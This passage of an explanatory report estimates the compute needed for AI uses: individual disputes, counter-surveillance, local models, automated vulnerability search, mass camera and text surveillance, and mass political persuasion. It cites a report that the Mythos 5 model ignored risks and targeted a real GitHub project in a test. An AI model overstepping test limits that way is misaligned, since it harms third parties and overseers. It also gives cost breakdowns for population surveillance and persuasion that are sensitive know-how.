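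An individual doesn't need many instances of a model to impose costs on institutions through litigation. Mondaq's *Hey Claude*, written from the employers' side, expects suits by self-represented people using AI to cost 10 to 15 per cent more to defend than ordinary suits brought by lawyers. One plaintiff filed 29 motions in a single case. Courts also have to handle the extra work, and as Shah and Levy point out in *Pro Se Automation*, they depend on human judgement at every stage and can't expect many more judges.

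Individuals can sometimes benefit when an institution automates. The War Horse, a news outlet covering the US military, describes a Marine Corps veteran who used ChatGPT to file a disability claim. The Department of Veterans Affairs was itself using AI, among other measures, to speed up claims, and its average response time had fallen from about five months to under three.

In most of these disputes, the institution's main advantage comes from its role in the process, not from running more copies of a model. An insurer, for example, writes the policy, holds the records and makes the initial decision. Extra copies would add little, as in the dispute over a deposit, although they could matter more in an open-ended negotiation between agents.

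### Finding out who is watching

Several of the best-known tools that individuals use to counter surveillance need no AI. In 2025 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, released Rayhunter, which detects fake phone masts. Police and others use these masts to make nearby phones connect and reveal their identities. Rayhunter runs on a cheap mobile hotspot and checks the signals from each mast against a set of rules. For example, it flags a mast that tries to move the phone onto the older, less secure 2G network. DeFlock, a map of cameras that read number plates, relies on volunteers to report where the cameras are.

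Identifying an official from a photograph takes AI, but only a narrow kind. In 2025 the artist Kyle McDonald built a website that uses face recognition to match pictures of Los Angeles police officers with official portraits from public records. The software does only this job and could not help with a contract, for example. Running more instances of it would not identify an officer whose portrait is missing. A mistaken match could also expose an uninvolved person to harassment.

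A capable language model is more useful for the paperwork. It can draft a request for a city's camera contracts, read the reply, and explain who can search the data and how long the city keeps it. This is the same kind of work as the earlier document-reading task and costs about as much.

These tools can help people avoid surveillance, but they don't stop it. Drivers who know where the cameras are can take another route, if there is one, and someone who detects a fake mast can switch off their phone. To get the cameras removed, people need a council willing to vote on it or a court willing to hear the case, and usually a group of residents who keep pressing. Mapping cameras is also a sum-of-efforts task. One volunteer can cover a neighbourhood, but a national map takes thousands, and giving each of them a better chatbot would add little.

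### What runs on a personal computer

Someone worried about surveillance may not want to send private papers to an AI provider. Gomes (2026) notes in *The Open-Weight Paradox* that free programs such as Ollama and LM Studio let people run compressed open-weight models on their own machines, without the monitoring that cloud services make possible.

Memory is the main limit on the size of model a person can run at home. At 4 bits per parameter, a gaming graphics card with 32 gigabytes of memory can hold a model of at most 64 billion parameters, and somewhat fewer in practice because the model also needs working space. Anyone can download DeepSeek's V3 model, released in 2024, but its 671 billion parameters would take up about 335 gigabytes, so hardly anyone can run it at home.

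This is why there are two lags behind the frontier. In May 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the best open models trailed the best closed ones by about four months. In August 2025, it estimated a lag of six to twelve months for models that fit on a single top-end gaming card. Models that fit on an ordinary laptop would be further behind. These comparisons rely on benchmarks, where small models may do better than in everyday use.

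For many personal tasks, such as explaining a tenancy agreement, it hardly matters if a model is a year behind the best. In the patient-advocacy test, DeepSeek V4 Pro came within four percentage points of the best closed models tested, well inside the margin of error, although the test did not include newer closed models such as GPT-6 Astra. On a long case with hidden information, a small model run at home could trail both DeepSeek V4 Pro and the closed models by much more.

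Local models also leave their users dependent on others. Lee and colleagues studied 7,681 accepted changes to llama.cpp, a program for running models locally, and concluded that local models let more people run and adapt AI but do not necessarily give them more influence over the system they rely on, such as which devices work well and how soon a new model becomes usable. Individual contributors made about 65 per cent of the changes in the project's earliest quarters but only about 30 per cent by 2026. The core team now works for Hugging Face, which runs the main website for distributing open models.

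Most people who want to check a hospital bill will never need that kind of influence, but they do need the tool to keep working. Sharp and colleagues point out that people with fewer alternatives are likely to rely more on agents, which exposes them more to poor quality and interruptions in service. With a downloaded model, they can avoid most of those interruptions, even if the model is a year out of date.

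## Does securing software take one good model or many runs?

Software security falls between the two kinds of use. A *vulnerability* is a mistake in a program that an attacker could use to break in, steal data or shut a system down. A company's own booking system has a limited amount of code, so one analyst with a few instances of a model can search it for vulnerabilities. Searching all the software that a country's hospitals, banks and power stations depend on takes many thousands of runs (a run is one instance working through one assignment), as well as people to check and repair what the instances find.

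### One owner's code and everyone's

Booz Allen, an American consulting firm, gave one analyst Claude Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic announced in April 2026 and kept from general release because of its hacking ability. In 12 days the analyst reviewed eight working systems containing 138 separate collections of code. According to unwire.hk's *Anthropic Claude 進駐美國政府雲端 即刻查出 12.9 萬漏洞* (2026), the firm says reviews of this size used to take a larger team several months. Booz Allen belonged to Anthropic's trial programme, and nobody knows how many flaws the review missed, but one analyst was able to complete it with the model.

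The owner may not need the newest model either. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tried several leading models on its own systems, and every one found something worth fixing. AISI adds that the models might have found more with larger token budgets. OpenAI offers roughly that option with a "Deep scan" that goes over the code several times and uses extra time and tokens, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's Daybreak brings AI agents to security testing and vulnerability fixes* (2026).

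Securing shared code is a much larger job. Most software is built partly from free *open-source* components, whose code anyone may read and reuse, and a single component can end up in millions of products. Nobody can finish searching this code for flaws, because programmers keep changing it. But repairs follow the best-shot rule, because one good fix published by a component's maintainers protects everyone who installs the update. A hospital that has never used AI benefits if somebody else's thousand AI instances find a flaw in Linux, the operating system on most of the world's servers.

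People do have to install the update, though, and a published fix can show attackers where the flaw was. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reports that the model could turn known but not yet widely fixed flaws into working attacks. Searching shared code also doesn't help much with private code. Electricity substations often run programs written years or decades ago, according to a trade magazine cited in Infobae's *Eléctricas de Estados Unidos usan la IA Mythos de Anthropic* (2026). If a power company's own software has a flaw, the company or its supplier has to find it.

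### What a search costs

DARPA, the research agency of the US defence department, ran a two-year contest called the AI Cyber Challenge for systems that find and repair software flaws without human help. For the final, in August 2025, the organisers planted 63 flaws in real open-source programs totalling 54 million lines of code. DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025) reports that the seven teams' systems found 54 of the planted flaws, or 86 per cent, and patched 43. (DARPA first counted 70 planted flaws, so some accounts give lower percentages.) The systems also found 18 flaws that nobody had planted, and patched 11 of them.

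The average cost was about $152 per successful task, but the cost per flaw was higher because each of seven teams could score several successes on the same flaw, such as a proof that it exists and a patch. DARPA's *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation* puts the total cost at $359,000, of which $82,000 paid for 1.9 million queries to language models and the rest for other computing. That is about $5,000 for each of the 72 distinct flaws, planted and real. The final did take scale, but a medium-sized company could afford the roughly $51,000 spent per team. The teams agreed to release their systems as open source, and by March 2026 the finalists had found 83 flaws in real software, according to Cybersecurity Dive.

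Carlini and colleagues at Anthropic had Mythos Preview rank a project's files by how likely each was to contain a flaw, then assigned one agent to each file, starting with the likeliest. A final agent checked whether each reported flaw was real and important. They report that about 1,000 runs on OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, cost under $20,000 and produced several dozen findings, including a serious 27-year-old flaw. Several hundred runs on FFmpeg, a widely used video program, cost about $10,000.

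The run that found the 27-year-old flaw cost less than $50, but nobody could have known in advance which run would find it. Someone with $50 and the same model would most likely have found nothing. Each agent had its own file, so the thousand runs were more like transcribing an archive than trying one mathematical problem a thousand times, and the benefit grew with the number of files searched. Searching less code costs proportionally less. At $20 a run, a company with 100 files worth examining could search each one once for $2,000.

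More runs can't always make up for a weaker model. Anthropic ran its models once on each of roughly 7,000 starting points in about a thousand open-source projects, and graded the crashes they caused on a five-level severity scale. Claude Opus 4.6, released two months before Mythos Preview, got no higher than the third level, which it reached once, while Mythos Preview reached the fifth level on ten programs. Anthropic was testing its own product, but AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* also found Mythos Preview to be a step up from earlier models.

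In November 2026, OpenAI's *A thousand fewer paths to root* described the largest of these searches, a single automated run over the Linux kernel (the core of the operating system). The $1.2 million run confirmed 948 flaws and drafted patches for them. Each flaw could give someone with an ordinary account on a machine complete control of it.

| Search | Total cost | Distinct flaws | Cost per flaw |
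|---|---|---|---|
| DARPA final, seven teams | $359,000 | 72 | About $5,000 |
| Mythos Preview on OpenBSD | Under $20,000 | Several dozen | A few hundred dollars |
| OpenAI's model on the Linux kernel | $1.2 million | 948 | About $1,300 |

The rows are only loosely comparable. The flaws differ in severity, and the DARPA and OpenAI figures include patches. The DARPA teams also used 2025 models and duplicated one another's work.

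Still, they allow a rough estimate of what it would cost to search the software a society shares. Searching a thousand projects would cost $20 million at OpenBSD's price and $1.2 billion at the Linux kernel's. One search would not be enough. Fort's *"Mythos" at Home, and It's Called AISLE* says that his company found three more flaws in FreeBSD, another operating system, after Anthropic had finished searching it. Governments and large companies can pay for this, and some already do. OpenAI's *Strengthening NATO and allied cyber defenses with AI* reports that NATO has used up to 300 billion tokens a month. At the earlier estimate of 0.8 to 8 million tokens per agent-workday, that equals 1,800 to 18,000 agents working full time.

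### Finding flaws faster than people can fix them

In April 2026 maintainers had fully patched fewer than 1 per cent of the potential vulnerabilities that Mythos Preview had found. Patching also lagged behind OpenAI's search for flaws in Linux. According to Hardwareluxx's *OpenAI meldet 948 Wege zu Root-Rechten unter Linux*, the agents reported 2,308 suspected flaws, reproduced 1,724 of them and built working attacks for 1,169, of which 948 remained after duplicates were merged. Ten days after the first reports, and after another round of manual checks, the kernel's developers had fixed 61 and were preparing patches for 43 more. The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers* reports a claim that the owners had patched all of them, which is hard to reconcile with those numbers.

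Some of Anthropic's partners reported at least 129,000 verified flaws between April and July. Anthropic has not said how many were severe or how many have been fixed. If each fix took two hours of a programmer's time, which is optimistic for old or critical systems, fixing them all would take about 140 person-years. In October Anthropic (2026) acknowledged that its partners' discoveries had not yet reduced the risk enough.

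Running more instances can also help with repairs, since models draft patches and check each other's reports. Human reviewers agreed exactly with Mythos Preview's severity ratings in 89 per cent of 198 reports, so maintainers might eventually let models do more of the checking. ITPro's *OpenAI says its new cyber-focused AI model found thousands of Linux kernel* quotes Linus Torvalds, who created Linux, writing in November that fixes were arriving faster than new reports, which "sounds lovely if true". For now, though, a defender who doubles the number of searches may mostly add to the reports waiting to be checked and fixed.

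### Can small models do the same work?

The best-known reply to Anthropic came from AISLE, a company that sells its own AI system for finding and fixing flaws. In *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, Fort isolated the relevant code for flaws that Anthropic had showcased and gave it to small, cheap models, most of them open-weight. All eight models spotted a serious flaw in FreeBSD. One has 20 billion parameters, small enough to fit on a gaming graphics card, and costs 11 cents per million tokens.

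The 27-year-old OpenBSD flaw was harder. Only one of the eight models gave a complete explanation of it, and one that had done well on FreeBSD classified the OpenBSD code as secure. Fort concludes that models' ability at security work is "jagged", with no single model best at everything, and that the expertise built into the surrounding system matters more than the model.

Critics objected that the small models had been shown where to look. *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated*, an essay on the dispute, says they were also given hints and a description of what to look for. A commenter on *Small models also found the vulnerabilities that Mythos found* compared Mythos's task to finding a needle in a haystack, and the small models' task to telling a needle from a single straw. Fort had conceded much of this in the original article, writing that the tests don't show small models discovering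 flaws unaided.

False alarms are a bigger problem. Fort gave six of the models the repaired FreeBSD code, three times each, and in 12 of the 18 trials they still reported a flaw. At that rate, a model that caught every real flaw in a program with 10,000 sections of code, ten of them flawed, would produce about 6,670 reports, of which ten would be right. The true rate is probably lower, because newly repaired code looks a lot like flawed code. But even if the model wrongly flagged only 1 per cent of the sound sections, about 100 of its 110 reports would be false.

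Fort argues that "a thousand adequate detectives" searching everywhere will find more flaws than one brilliant detective who has to guess where to look. This favors scale over model quality if there is an inexpensive way to separate real flaws from false reports. Some kinds of flaw can be checked this way. Carlini and colleagues used a standard tool that detects when a program misuses its memory, and had no false positives on FFmpeg. Other flaws need a person or a better model to confirm them. AISLE reports more than 180 externally confirmed flaws in over 30 projects, found with a mixture of models. This is good evidence that a defender without Mythos Preview can do serious work, but much weaker evidence for the smallest models, because AISLE's full system found the flaws.

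### What a larger budget buys

The repeated-attempts formula assumes separate attempts, but a defender can also let one attempt run for longer. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* measured this with limits of up to 50 million tokens per attempt. Success rose roughly with the logarithm of the tokens used, so every doubling of the budget added about the same number of percentage points. For about 8 per cent of the tasks, the models succeeded only after the limit rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. In AISI's later tests, the newest models kept improving beyond 100 million tokens.

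AISI gives the example of a model that succeeds 5 per cent of the time with 2 million tokens and might reach 30 per cent with 50 million. That is a gain of about 5.4 percentage points per doubling of tokens. If the pattern continued, reaching 60 per cent would take another 48-fold increase, to 2.4 billion tokens. At the 85 cents per million that AISI paid in another test, one attempt would cost under $2 with 2 million tokens, $43 with 50 million and about $2,000 with 2.4 billion. Few organisations could spend $2,000 on every file they own, though many could spend it on one important question.

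These tasks mostly measure attacking skills, so the results may not carry over to defence. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026) compared the two and found that extra inference improved performance on attack exercises, while performance on investigations of past attacks followed a different pattern.

Defenders can also get much of this ability from open-weight models. In July 2026, AISI judged in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that two of them, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well as leading closed models released four to seven months earlier. For most of 2025, the gap had been six to ten months. The open models were also cheaper. On tasks that both could solve every time, DeepSeek V4-Pro cost 28 cents per task, compared with $12.50 for Claude Opus 4.5. However, the closed models in that comparison predate Mythos Preview, and AISI warned that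 open models might not repeat Mythos Preview's jump in performance. A later open-weight model, Kimi K3, beat GLM-5.2 but still trailed the leading American models by a wide margin, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*.

### Who may use the strongest models

Money alone does not buy access to the most capable security models. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to defenders it had selected, through Project Glasswing. The first partners included Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, along with more than 40 organisations that maintain important software. In June, Anthropic added about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries. In September, OpenAI similarly planned to release GPT-6 Astra broadly but limited its full cyber capabilities to a small group of testers (Fried, 2026, *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber capabilities*).

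The companies restrict access to give defenders time. A model that finds flaws for defenders can also find them for criminals, and a developer cannot recall an open-weight model once people have copied it. If the four-to-seven-month lag held, an open-weight equal of Mythos Preview would arrive between August and November 2026. Each flaw that maintainers fixed before then would leave attackers one fewer to exploit with it. Carlini and colleagues expect defenders to benefit most in the long run, but think attackers could gain first if developers release such models carelessly. Because the fixes are shared, people outside the programme also get some of its protection.

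The benefit of a head start depends on how much defenders repair in that time, so the slow patching weakens the case for one. Access limits may also hold back the people who would do the repairs. The Vanguard USA reports that security researchers complain that limits on OpenAI's defender programme leave them worse off than attackers, who can use open-weight models with the safeguards removed.

Anthropic and the government also decide who gets access. Duke Energy and other American power companies, which own the kind of private code that outsiders' fixes don't reach, spent months asking both for access before they got it in late summer. Governments can also cut access off. Kumari's *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* reports that US export controls forced Anthropic to suspend the successor model, Mythos 5, in June. The government later lifted the controls,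 and approved American organisations regained access. Not all the chosen users are defenders. The Indian Express' *Centre's key cybersecurity agency secures access to Anthropic's Mythos AI model* cites a Financial Times report that Anthropic was helping the US National Security Agency use Mythos for offensive operations.

Both companies have loosened their limits on access since October. Anthropic introduced three levels of verified access and began offering open-source projects free regular scans, so maintainers get the results without access to the model. Mondo's *OpenAI stvorio AI čudovište* reports that in November OpenAI opened an older security model, GPT-5.6 Cyber, to all the customers in its offensive-testing programme, and the defenders' version of GPT-6 Astra to more organisations and individual researchers. OpenAI kept its newest security model, GPT-6 Cyber, for selected customers.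 By December, vetted security teams in the American public sector could use Mythos 5.2 through a government cloud service.

India's national cybersecurity agency had also received access to Mythos by November, but it tested the model only on small sets of data. Its officials were reluctant to send sensitive government code to a foreign company's servers. They could instead search with an open-weight model on their own machines, but it would be several months behind.

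## How much compute does it take to watch a whole population?

Watching a population is the usual example of a use that needs vast amounts of inference. The amount needed grows in proportion to the number of people and cameras, but a country has a limited number of each, so the total cost is limited too. At early 2026 prices, using a model to watch every surveillance camera in the United States would have cost about $30 billion a year. Using one to read 15,000 words a day from every American would have cost less than a hundredth of that.

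### Every camera in the United States

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel published the camera estimate in March 2026 in *The most important question nobody's asking about AI*. He assumed 100 million cameras, one still frame from each every ten seconds, 1,000 tokens per frame, and an open-weight model that processes images for 10 cents per million tokens.

A camera that sends one frame every ten seconds produces 8,640 frames a day. At 1,000 tokens per frame, that is 8.64 million tokens, which cost 86 cents at 10 cents per million. Over a year, this comes to about $315 for one camera and $31.5 billion for all 100 million.

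The cost changes in proportion to each assumption. Processing one frame a second would cost $315 billion, and one a minute about $5 billion. Patel's estimate also covers only the model's input. Writing a 100-token note on every frame would add $16 billion at OpenAI's price for GPT-6 Luna's output, 50 cents per million tokens. A note might describe a man in a red coat without identifying him. Identifying him would require face recognition and a collection of portraits to match him against.

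A government with the money would still need the computing capacity. The cameras would produce 864 trillion tokens a day, far more than any one company is known to process:

| Who | Tokens processed per day | The cameras would need |
|---|---|---|
| Google, July 2025 | About 35 trillion | 25 times as many |
| Google, May 2026 | About 105 trillion | 8 times as many |
| All of China, June 2026 | About 500 trillion | 1.7 times as many |

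The first figure is Epoch AI's. The second is from *I/O 2026*, where Google's chief executive put the total at more than 3.2 quadrillion tokens a month (Pichai, 2026). The Chinese figure is from TechNode's *China's daily AI token usage tops 500 trillion as compute demand grows* (2026). All of these totals are rising fast. In March 2026 China's data regulator had put the country's use at 140 trillion tokens a day (Fortune, 2026). *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Google's traffic from outside developers grew from 19 billion tokens a minute in May to nearly 32 billion in October. If the rest of Google's traffic grew as quickly, which is a guess, the cameras would now need about five times Google's total.

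Token totals are only a rough guide to capacity, because a small model does much less arithmetic per token than a large one. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI had about 480,000 H100-equivalents for inference in 2025, enough for roughly 10²⁵ operations a day. If Patel's cheap model has 10 billion active parameters and does two operations per parameter for each token, processing the camera footage would take 1.7 × 10²⁵ operations a day, or about 830,000 H100-equivalents. A model of GPT-5's estimated size would need 4 to 25 million. These numbers may be somewhat high, since chips tend to process input more efficiently than they generate output.

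Only a large state or one of the biggest technology companies could assemble 830,000 such chips for one purpose. Google expected to spend $180 to $190 billion on capital investment in 2026, about six times Patel's figure for the yearly cost.

The pictures also have to reach the chips. Cameras vary widely, so 100 kilobytes a frame is a rough assumption, but at that size one day's frames would fill 86,000 terabytes. A government that deleted the frames and kept only the 100-token notes would need about 350 terabytes of storage a day.

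### How fast the price is falling

Patel expects the price of a given level of ability to fall tenfold every year, which would cut the bill to about $3 billion in 2027 and $300 million in 2028. The evidence supports a steep fall, but not necessarily a tenfold one. Epoch AI found that prices fell by a factor of between 9 and 900 a year, depending on the level of performance, and was unsure whether the fastest falls would last. *The Price of Progress* (2025), from the research group MIT FutureTech, estimates that prices usually fall by a factor of 5 to 10 a year. It also cites earlier work in which the cost of solving problems fell by a factor of 24.5 a year on one mathematics test and 3.2 on another.

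Patel priced an open-weight model, and *How Fast is Algorithmic Progress in AI Inference?* finds that prices of open models have fallen significantly less than prices overall. A slower fall makes a large difference within a few years:

| Yearly price fall | 2026 | 2027 | 2028 | 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times | $31.5 billion | $3.2 billion | $315 million | $3 million |
| 5 times | $31.5 billion | $6.3 billion | $1.3 billion | $50 million |
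| 3 times | $31.5 billion | $10.5 billion | $3.5 billion | $390 million |

The prices customers pay can also rise. Global Times' *China's token prices double, usage triples amid AI application boom* (2026) reports a Chinese research institute's finding that the average price of model services in China nearly doubled between late 2025 and 2026. That average includes newer and more capable models, so it doesn't contradict the falling price of a fixed level of ability. But a government buying 864 trillion tokens a day would add greatly to demand and might have to pay more than the going rate.

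Even with the slowest of these falls in cost, a medium-sized country could afford the cameras by 2030, because the amount of work is roughly fixed, unlike in a contest. A government could spend the savings on processing more frames or running a better model, but it wouldn't need to.

### Text costs far less than video

Suppose a model reads 20,000 tokens a day for each of 330 million people. This is a generous assumption. 20,000 tokens is about 15,000 words, close to the 16,000 that *Are Women Really More Talkative Than Men?* (Mehl et al., 2007) estimated people speak in a day, and few people write nearly that much. The total is 6.6 trillion tokens a day. At Patel's price of 10 cents per million tokens, that costs $660,000 a day, or $241 million a year.

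| Tokens per person per day | Total per day | Yearly cost at $0.10 per million | Yearly cost at $10 per million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 0.66 trillion | $24 million | $2.4 billion |
| 20,000 | 6.6 trillion | $241 million | $24 billion |
| 200,000 | 66 trillion | $2.4 billion | $241 billion |

Computing capacity is hardly an obstacle to monitoring text. With the same 10-billion-parameter model, the workload in the middle row would take about 6,300 H100-equivalents. According to Pichai, Google's AI developer tools were processing more than three trillion tokens a day in May 2026, and top companies about one trillion. A national government could therefore read its citizens' messages using a few times as many tokens as a large company already does for ordinary business.

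At 73 cents per person per year, reading everything from a town of 50,000 people would cost about $36,500 a year, and reading everything from 1,000 journalists and opposition politicians would cost $730. Even at $10 per million tokens, reading everything from those 1,000 people would cost only $73,000. A government that already knows whom it wants to watch needs little more than access to a model and to those people's messages, while the scale of its compute matters when it wants to watch everyone.

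### Filtering first

Nobody has to choose between a cheap model and a good one. A cheap model can read everything and pass the interesting part to a stronger model. If the cheap model costs c₁ per token, the strong one costs c₂, and the first passes on a fraction f of the material, the average cost per token is

c₁ + f × c₂

Reading 20,000 tokens per person per day for a population of 330 million costs $24 billion a year with a model priced at $10 per million tokens. If a model priced at 10 cents per million reads everything first and passes 1 per cent to the $10 model, each stage costs $241 million a year. The total is $482 million, a fiftieth as much. Passing on less than 1 per cent can save at most another $241 million, because the first model still has to read everything.

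The first filter can be cheaper still if it isn't a language model. Simple software in a camera can detect when nothing has moved. If it filtered out 95 per cent of frames, Patel's $31.5 billion would fall to $1.6 billion. A list of suspicious words can filter text messages in a similar way.

The first filter saves compute but misses some relevant messages. If it recognises 80 per cent of them, the stronger model never receives the other fifth, however good it is. People who know they are being watched can also avoid suspicious words, and a word list will miss a euphemism that a language model might recognise.

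### What watching one person used to cost

Surveillance was once expensive enough that cost alone protected most people. *Tiny Constables and the Cost of Surveillance* (Bankston and Soltani, 2014) calculates the hourly cost of following one suspect by different methods. The paper was a response to a US Supreme Court case about a tracker that police had put on a man's car for 28 days.

| Method | Cost per hour |
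|---|---|
| Covert pursuit by a team in five cars | $275 |
| Covert pursuit on foot by five officers | $250 |
| GPS tracker on a car, over 28 days | $0.36 |
| Phone location from the cheapest carrier, over 28 days | $0.04 |

"Tiny Constables and the Cost of Surveillance" proposed that a new surveillance method should count as violating people's expectation of privacy if it costs at most a tenth as much as the old one. GPS tracking met that test, costing less than a seven-hundredth as much as following someone in cars.

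At Patel's prices, a model watching one camera costs 3.6 cents an hour, about the same as tracking a phone's location. An officer watching the same camera at $50 an hour, the rate Bankston and Soltani used, would cost about 1,400 times as much. Reading one person's 20,000 tokens a day costs less than a hundredth of a cent an hour. The comparison overstates the model's advantage, because the officers in the cars also understood what they saw and could act on it. But language models make it cheap to go through what people said and did, including people nobody suspects, whereas GPS and phone records made it cheap to locate a suspect.

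### Was analysis the missing ingredient?

Patel thinks much mass surveillance was already legal in the United States, but agencies lacked the staff to watch every camera and read every message. Domestic mass surveillance was part of a dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon in early 2026. Anthropic refused to let the government use its Claude models for it, and the Pentagon declared the company a supply-chain risk. *The age of spying* (Yank-Jacobs, 2026) relays The Atlantic's report that the Pentagon wanted Claude to analyse data that could include Americans' movements, card transactions and search queries. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had argued a few weeks earlier that such information used to be hard to sort through because there was so much of it, and that AI would change this.

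According to Patel, the Pentagon argued that a supplier should allow "all lawful purposes" because the law already forbids mass surveillance. Patel answers that the National Security Agency once interpreted a law on "relevant" records as permission to collect practically every American's phone records.

OpenAI signed its own agreement with the Pentagon. *Mass surveillance, red lines, and a crazy weekend*, a personal essay by a member of OpenAI's staff, describes a shared understanding that the department won't use the company's models for domestic mass surveillance, including by analysing commercially available data about people in the United States. At the time, OpenAI wasn't working with the Pentagon's intelligence agencies, and the contract didn't cover domestic agencies such as the FBI. The essay also argues that a provider's safeguards could prevent mass surveillance without being perfect,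 because it takes so many requests. A provider might miss one request about one person, but is much less likely to miss a hundred million.

That protection disappears when a government runs an open-weight model on its own chips. Patel expects open models capable of this work by 2028 at the latest, and doubts that citizens will be able to use AI against the state as effectively as the state uses it against them.

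The main constraint has varied among real surveillance systems, and in one of the largest known cases it was storage. The Guardian's *'A million calls an hour'* (2025) reported that Unit 8200, Israel's military surveillance agency, had been storing recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's cloud since 2022. Israel already had access to the calls through its control of the telephone networks, but its own servers couldn't hold a whole population's conversations. By July 2025 the military had about 11,500 terabytes of data in Microsoft's data centres, or roughly 200 million hours of audio. Intelligence officers used the archive to go back through the calls of people who had come to their attention. In September 2025 Microsoft cut off the unit's access to some of its cloud and AI services.

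The intelligence agency that already has that archive of recordings could have a model read the transcripts at little expense. At 150 spoken words a minute, 200 million hours come to about 2.4 trillion tokens, which would cost $240,000 to process at 10 cents per million, not counting the cost of transcription.

China had enormous surveillance and censorship systems before it had capable language models. *The Party's AI* (2025), by the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, a think tank partly funded by the Australian government, describes how AI now does much of the country's online censorship, scanning posts and removing forbidden ones within seconds. The platforms already have the data, because people post on them, and they still employ human reviewers for political and cultural judgements that the software gets wrong. Here, models make an existing bureaucracy faster and let it cover more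 material.

American agencies buy large amounts of commercially available information, including location data from phones, according to a report by a panel advising the Director of National Intelligence that was declassified in 2023. The panel recommended that the agencies catalogue what they were buying. Agencies could already search much of this data with ordinary databases, since a location record is only a phone's identifier, a place and a time. Language models are more useful when the material is messy. The OpenAI essay cites research in which models linked anonymous writing to named people at scale.

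American surveillance systems still use human staff too. WIRED's *ICE Wants to Build Out a 24/7 Social Media Surveillance Team* (2025) reported that Immigration and Customs Enforcement planned to hire nearly 30 contractors to search social media for leads around the clock. A team that small could follow up on what software finds but couldn't read a whole country's posts.

Analysis was therefore the main obstacle for video and ordinary conversation, because there was too much for people to watch or hear. For phone locations and payments, getting the data was a bigger obstacle than analyzing it. Patel overstates how freely the US government can get such data. He writes that Americans have no constitutional protection for data they share with a third party, but the Supreme Court held in *Carpenter v. United States* (2018) that police generally need a warrant for a person's phone-location history.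 The ruling did not settle whether the government can avoid the warrant requirement by buying similar data from a broker. The government also can't access all of Patel's 100 million cameras at will, because many belong to shops and households.

### False alarms and the people to act on them

As in the search for software flaws, most alarms will be false when the people a government is looking for are rare. Suppose 3,300 people in a population of 330 million, or one in 100,000, are planning a violent attack, and a model that reads everyone's messages flags 90 per cent of them and 0.1 per cent of everyone else. It would flag 2,970 plotters and about 330,000 innocent people, so fewer than one in a hundred of the people flagged would be plotters.

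If p is the share of real targets, s the share of them that the model catches, and e the share of other people it wrongly flags, the share of flags that are correct is

ps / (ps + (1 − p)e)

When p is very small, the number of flags depends almost entirely on e. At two hours per flag, investigators would need about 670,000 hours, or roughly 370 person-years. If the model made that many mistakes every day instead of once, the work would be impossible.

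More inference can reduce the number of false flags. Suppose a stronger model rereads the flagged cases, keeps 95 per cent of the real plotters and clears 99 per cent of the innocent. That leaves about 2,800 plotters and 3,300 innocent people, so nearly half the remaining flags would be right. Rereading the 333,000 flagged people's messages for a year at $10 per million tokens would cost about $24 million. But this works only if the two models make different mistakes, and both might wrongly flag, for example, a novelist researching a bombing.

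False alarms are much less of a problem for a government that wants to find its critics, because critics are common. If a tenth of the population had criticised the president, the same model would flag about 30 million critics and 300,000 other people, so 99 per cent of its flags would be right. A government that mainly wants to frighten people may not care about false alarms.

It would then need some way to act on 30 million names. East Germany relied on full-time secret police and on informants who made up about 1 per cent of the population, according to the OpenAI essay. The same share of the United States would be 3.3 million people, any of whom might leak or refuse an order. The essay warns that AI could replace many of them. Its hypothetical example is a tax agency staffed by AI, whose leaders order investigations of their political enemies. Each AI agent would see only an ordinary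 audit and might have no way to tell why its target was chosen.

Investigating each of 30 million critics for one day would cost between $240 million and $2.4 billion, at the earlier estimate of $8 to $80 for an agent's working day. That is up to ten times the yearly cost of reading the whole country's messages. Arresting the critics would still require police, courts and prisons, but agents could do the paperwork that makes up most of the work of auditing their taxes or holding up their permits.

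## Does mass persuasion need vast inference?

Persuading a whole electorate with AI would take far less inference than watching it through cameras. Suppose a model holds ten conversations of 10,000 tokens with each of 150 million voters, roughly the number who vote in an American presidential election. That takes 15 trillion tokens, costing $150 million at $10 per million tokens or $15 million at $1. Patel's cameras would produce more than fifty times as many tokens in a single day. Epoch AI put OpenAI's output in 2025 at about 19 trillion tokens a day, so the whole campaign would use less than one day's output.

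A national campaign could pay $15 million, though few individuals could. *AI Chatbots Are Reshaping Political Persuasion*, from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, reports that American campaigns spent $1.9 billion on online political advertising in the 2024 election cycle. The inference would cost between 1 and 8 per cent of that.

The campaign would still need many instances. If it spread the conversations over 100 days and each lasted 15 minutes, about 156,000 would be running at any moment. They would use about 104 million tokens a minute, two and a half times the highest rate limit OpenAI publishes for its customers. But the cost is at most $1 per voter, so a candidate in a town of 5,000 voters could do the same for $5,000 or less.

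### What the estimate leaves out

A chatbot rereads the whole conversation before each reply. If a conversation has n turns of t tokens each, the rereading adds up to

t + 2t + … + (n − 1)t = t × n(n − 1)/2

Ten turns of 1,000 tokens therefore add 45,000 tokens of rereading to the original 10,000. At GPT-6.2 Sol's cached input price of 10 cents per million tokens, the rereading costs less than half a cent per conversation, or about $7 million for the electorate. If the provider charged $10 per million for the reread tokens instead, the total would rise from $150 million to $825 million.

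However, 10,000 tokens is a generous length for a conversation. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports that its chatbots wrote 294 words per reply over a median of six turns. That is about 2,400 tokens. Hidden "thinking" or web searches could add more. The estimate's biggest omission is the cost of finding 150 million people who will talk to a chatbot about politics.

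### Bigger models, better tuning or more words

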